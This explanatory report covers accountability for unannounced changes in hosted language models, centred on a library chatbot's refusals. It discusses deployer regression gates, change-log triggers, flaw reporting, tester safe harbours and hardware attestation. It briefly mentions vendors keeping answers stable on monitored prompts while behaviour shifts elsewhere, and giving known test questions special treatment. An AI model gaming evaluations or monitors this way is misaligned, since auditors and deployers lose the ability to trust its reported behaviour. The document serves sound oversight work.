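Anyone who finds a company at fault should also give it a chance to reply. The host might show that the vendor had required the rule in their contract, so both companies shared the blame.

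A vendor could misuse the scale by refusing to respond until a critic had established the cause, which requires evidence that only the vendor or its host can provide. A well-documented observation is enough reason to ask the vendor for an explanation.

### What deployers can test and record

The library can't stop its vendor from updating the model, but it can often decide whether to adopt a new version. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a procedure for this in three parts:

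- A "production contract" lists the behaviour that the deployer requires. Despite the name, it is a set of rules that the deployer writes for itself, not an agreement with the vendor.
- A regression suite, a set of tests to repeat after every change, groups the test questions by type of risk.
- A "compatibility gate" compares each group's results with the contract and holds back the update if any group fails.

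In one example, a coding assistant has to pass more than 95% of its tests on database tasks, format every structured output correctly and produce no security violations. Each group of tests is scored separately because an improvement in one could otherwise hide a failure in another. These tests could have caught the formatting marks that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 put around its code.

The library might limit how far the refusal rates for countries A and B can differ, in percentage points. Suppose it asks a hundred questions about each country, and each question independently has a 4% chance of being refused. With a limit of three points, the rule would block about one harmless update in five by chance. With a limit of ten, it would block fewer than one in a thousand, but if the true rate for A had risen to 15%, the update would still pass nearly half the time. Asking more questions would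 reduce both kinds of error but cost more. Chishti and colleagues set their own thresholds by intuition and leave choosing better ones as an open problem.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that the deployer keep a fixed set of tests that includes past failures, and rerun it whenever the vendor, model version, prompts or document collection changes. The library would test its chatbot after a large change to its catalogue as well as after an update from the vendor. It also needs to run the tests on a schedule to catch updates the vendor doesn't announce.

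Pinning a version, which means selecting a particular snapshot of the model, gives the library time to test the next version before switching. But the software around the model can still change. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2025 postmortem in which Anthropic described errors that misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 and bugs that inserted stray characters into answers. The interface customers used hadn't changed, so they had no new version to reject.

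There is still little evidence that the procedure works. Chishti and colleagues tried 25 prompts by hand on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times through the public website. They found problems with structured output that an overall score could have hidden. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of an unannounced change. But the same prompt could pass in one run and fail in another, so chance explains the result at least as well. The trial didn't measure how many failures the procedure would prevent in a working product.

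If an update fails the tests, the library could stay on the earlier snapshot, switch to another vendor or offer readers an ordinary catalogue search. Switching vendors may end the refusals without revealing their cause, so the library should save the failed answers first.

The library should also log the complete text it sends, including its own instructions, and the settings, time, reply and any version identifier returned. With this record, the library can prove that its instructions never mentioned country A, but not what the host or vendor added afterwards. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, since readers' questions about politics are sensitive. The library could keep its test questions indefinitely and delete readers' conversations after a short time unless somebody complains.

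The library can do all this without knowing how the model works. It can answer for its choice of product, its own instructions, the tests it ran, the warnings it gave readers and its response to the first complaint. If no reasonable test would have caught a hidden fault in training, the library isn't to blame, but it may still owe a reader a remedy, as Air Canada owed Moffatt.

### What vendors can offer while the weights stay closed

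A lasting snapshot would remove doubt about whether two tests reached the same model. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that vendors let users select an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period and give credible assurances that they haven't changed. They know of no vendor that does so. One host, Replicate, comes close by labeling each deployment with a content hash, a code calculated from its files that changes if the files do. Customers can still query old deployments by their hashes, though they have to trust Replicate to run the one they ask for.

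A vendor's snapshot of a closed model would help assign blame only if it included the system prompt, filter and routing rules. Without these, the preserved model might answer questions that the original product refused.

A vendor could store the complete configuration of each old version and restart it when an auditor or court needs it. Keeping every version running instead would tie up expensive hardware and leave known security flaws in service. Some old versions already remain available elsewhere after the vendor retires them. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but AWS listed it until 10 September, so researchers might have been able to repeat a test for another 143 days, although not necessarily with the same software around the model. Testing a preserved version can show that the refusals began with a particular release, but not why the vendor trained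 the model that way or who approved the release.

#### Change logs and incident reports

The librarian could find out what changed on 12 May from a change log, but only if it covered prompts and filters as well as new models. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure:

- A capability trigger applies when benchmark results or refusals change by more than a set amount, or when a dangerous new ability appears. The vendor then has to repeat its full evaluation.
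- A drift trigger applies when the answers to a large set of fixed prompts change measurably. The vendor then has to update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies whenever the vendor changes a system prompt, filter, router, tool or similar part. The vendor then has to record the change publicly within a fixed time.

The component trigger would help the librarian most, because the vendor would have to report a new filter even if nobody had noticed its effects. The drift trigger could expose effects the vendor didn't intend. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations. They also acknowledge that a vendor could keep the model's answers to the fixed prompts stable while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Changing the prompts regularly, or keeping some of them secret, would make this harder.

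Vendors would have more paperwork, and a detailed entry about a filter could help people get round it. The public entry could give only the date, the component and the purpose, while auditors could see the exact rule. The librarian could then learn that a filter changed on the day the refusals began, but she would still need a test to show that the change caused them.

Incident reports can include what the vendor knew, which change logs usually leave out. A useful report would list the versions affected, the warnings staff received, the tests they ran before release and the explanations they ruled out. It would also keep observations separate from conclusions, as Arslan suggests. However, opponents can quote the vendor's admissions in court, and readers still won't learn about failures it chose not to report.

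Outsiders can report problems too. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call on developers to give independent researchers better protection and better ways to report flaws. The paper behind their appeal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposes that vendors run programmes for disclosing flaws, modelled on the rewards software companies pay for finding bugs. It also proposes a shared system for passing reports on, because a flaw in one company's model may affect other companies' models.

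Such a system would help with questions of fault as well as repairs. If the librarian reports the refusals on 16 June and receives a dated acknowledgement, the vendor can't later claim that it first heard of them in September. The report wouldn't prove what the vendor knew before June.

#### Protection for testers

A safe harbour is a promise that people who follow certain rules won't face legal action or lose access for their research. Abraham and Bucknall recommend that regulators create one for independent testing. They suggest that testers might have to disclose their methods, work without commercial intent and notify the vendor within a fixed period. Allowing this notice after the test would be better, since a vendor that knew the questions in advance could give those questions special treatment.

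*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) rejects blanket immunity for testers and would deny protection to those who misuse sensitive information or fail to disclose flaws responsibly. In a dispute, testers would therefore have to show that they had followed the rules. Vendors can act before any law is passed by publishing explicit permission to test, providing a channel for reports and promising not to retaliate.

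Attackers and competitors may pose as researchers, so the vendor's staff would have to check more cases by hand. But more people could test the vendor's products and publish unwelcome results. That would reduce uncertainty about how widespread a problem is, but it wouldn't reveal the cause, because testers would still have only the same access as ordinary customers.

#### Proof of which system is running

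All of these measures rely on the vendor or host to run the system it says it is running. Hardware attestation replaces part of that trust with a check by the processor. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a machine that even the operator of the server can't normally read or alter. A vendor could use it as follows:

1. The vendor has an independent auditor test its system, and publishes the system's measurement, which is a hash of the exact software and data.
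2. The server loads the system into the protected area, and the processor calculates the measurement again.
3. The customer's program sends a new random number. The processor returns a signed report that contains this number, the measurement and the encryption key for the connection.
4. The customer's program checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the two measurements match.

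The random number prevents the server from reusing an old report, and the key ties the report to this connection. If the measurement covers the model, the system prompt and the filters, attestation could prove, without revealing the weights, that the system on sale is the one in the published evaluation. None of the nine vendors on the scorecard offers such proof.

Attestation could also help show whether the vendor or the host caused a refusal. Suppose the vendor's model runs inside the protected area, the host's filter runs outside it, and the librarian's connection stays encrypted until it reaches the protected area. The filter then can't read her question or write a reply to it. If she still gets a refusal, it must have come from the vendor's software inside the protected area. If the refusals stop, the host's filter becomes a much more likely cause.

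*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". A matching measurement is reassuring only if somebody has inspected the source code and can show that it produces the software that was measured. Attackers can also sometimes extract secrets from protected areas by observing the hardware. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence also depends on an up-to-date list of approved measurements and on trust in the chip manufacturer's systems.

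Attestation doesn't automatically prove which system wrote a given answer. *AEX* (2026) describes a lighter method in which a service signs a receipt linking each request to its complete output. A receipt could show whether a customer had cropped a warning out of a screenshot. It wouldn't show which model produced the answer, so the two methods work best together.

Cai and colleagues regard trusted hardware as promising because it slows a large model much less than cryptographic proofs would. But it requires particular equipment, and a host that wants to substitute a cheaper model has little reason to install it. A vendor that often edits its system prompt would also have to publish a new measurement after each edit. Even with perfect attestation, the librarian would know only which system refused her questions. She would still have to ask the people who built it why, and what their tests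 had shown.

### Who can answer for what

Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, argue that every party in the supply chain should answer for its own contribution. Vendors would supply documentation, test results and guarantees, which independent auditors would check and deployers would rely on in their contracts. Users would also answer for misuse, but Percy and d'Avila Garcez stress that this shouldn't shift blame away from developers.

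They also warn against making people responsible for things they can't control. In their example, a human therapist supervises several chatbots and takes over only when one produces an answer on a list of warning signs. If a chatbot causes harm in some other way, the therapist may get the blame without having had a real chance to intervene. A small deployer can be in a similar position if it is held responsible for a model that its vendor changes without notice.

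The same reasoning applies to a vendor whose customer misuses its model in a way that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped. But choosing not to test its system or keep records shouldn't excuse a party from blame. The table therefore lists what each party knows or could reasonably find out.

| Party | Levers it holds | Knowledge it has or could obtain | What it can fairly be asked to answer for |
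|---|---|---|---|
| User | Their own questions and files, and the choice to rely on an answer | Their own conversations and any warnings they saw | Deliberate misuse, ignoring clear warnings, and the accuracy of a complaint |
| Outside researcher | Test questions, public settings, and comparisons between services | Their own test records and published documents | The accuracy and wording of their claims, and the safe handling of any flaws they find |
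| Deployer | Its own instructions, documents and filters, and the choice of vendor, version and fallback | Its settings, test results and users' complaints | Its own settings, reasonable testing, warnings to users, and a prompt response to complaints |
| Host | Hardware, numerical precision, serving software, and any prompts or filters it adds | Its operating logs and its own changes | Serving the model it advertises, testing and disclosing its changes, and preserving records |
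| Vendor | Training, release decisions and default instructions, and filters and routing on its own service | Training records, internal tests, staff warnings and incident reports, but often not the mechanism inside the network | Testing for foreseeable faults, accurate claims about safety, repairing known problems, and explaining its decisions even when it can't explain the network |
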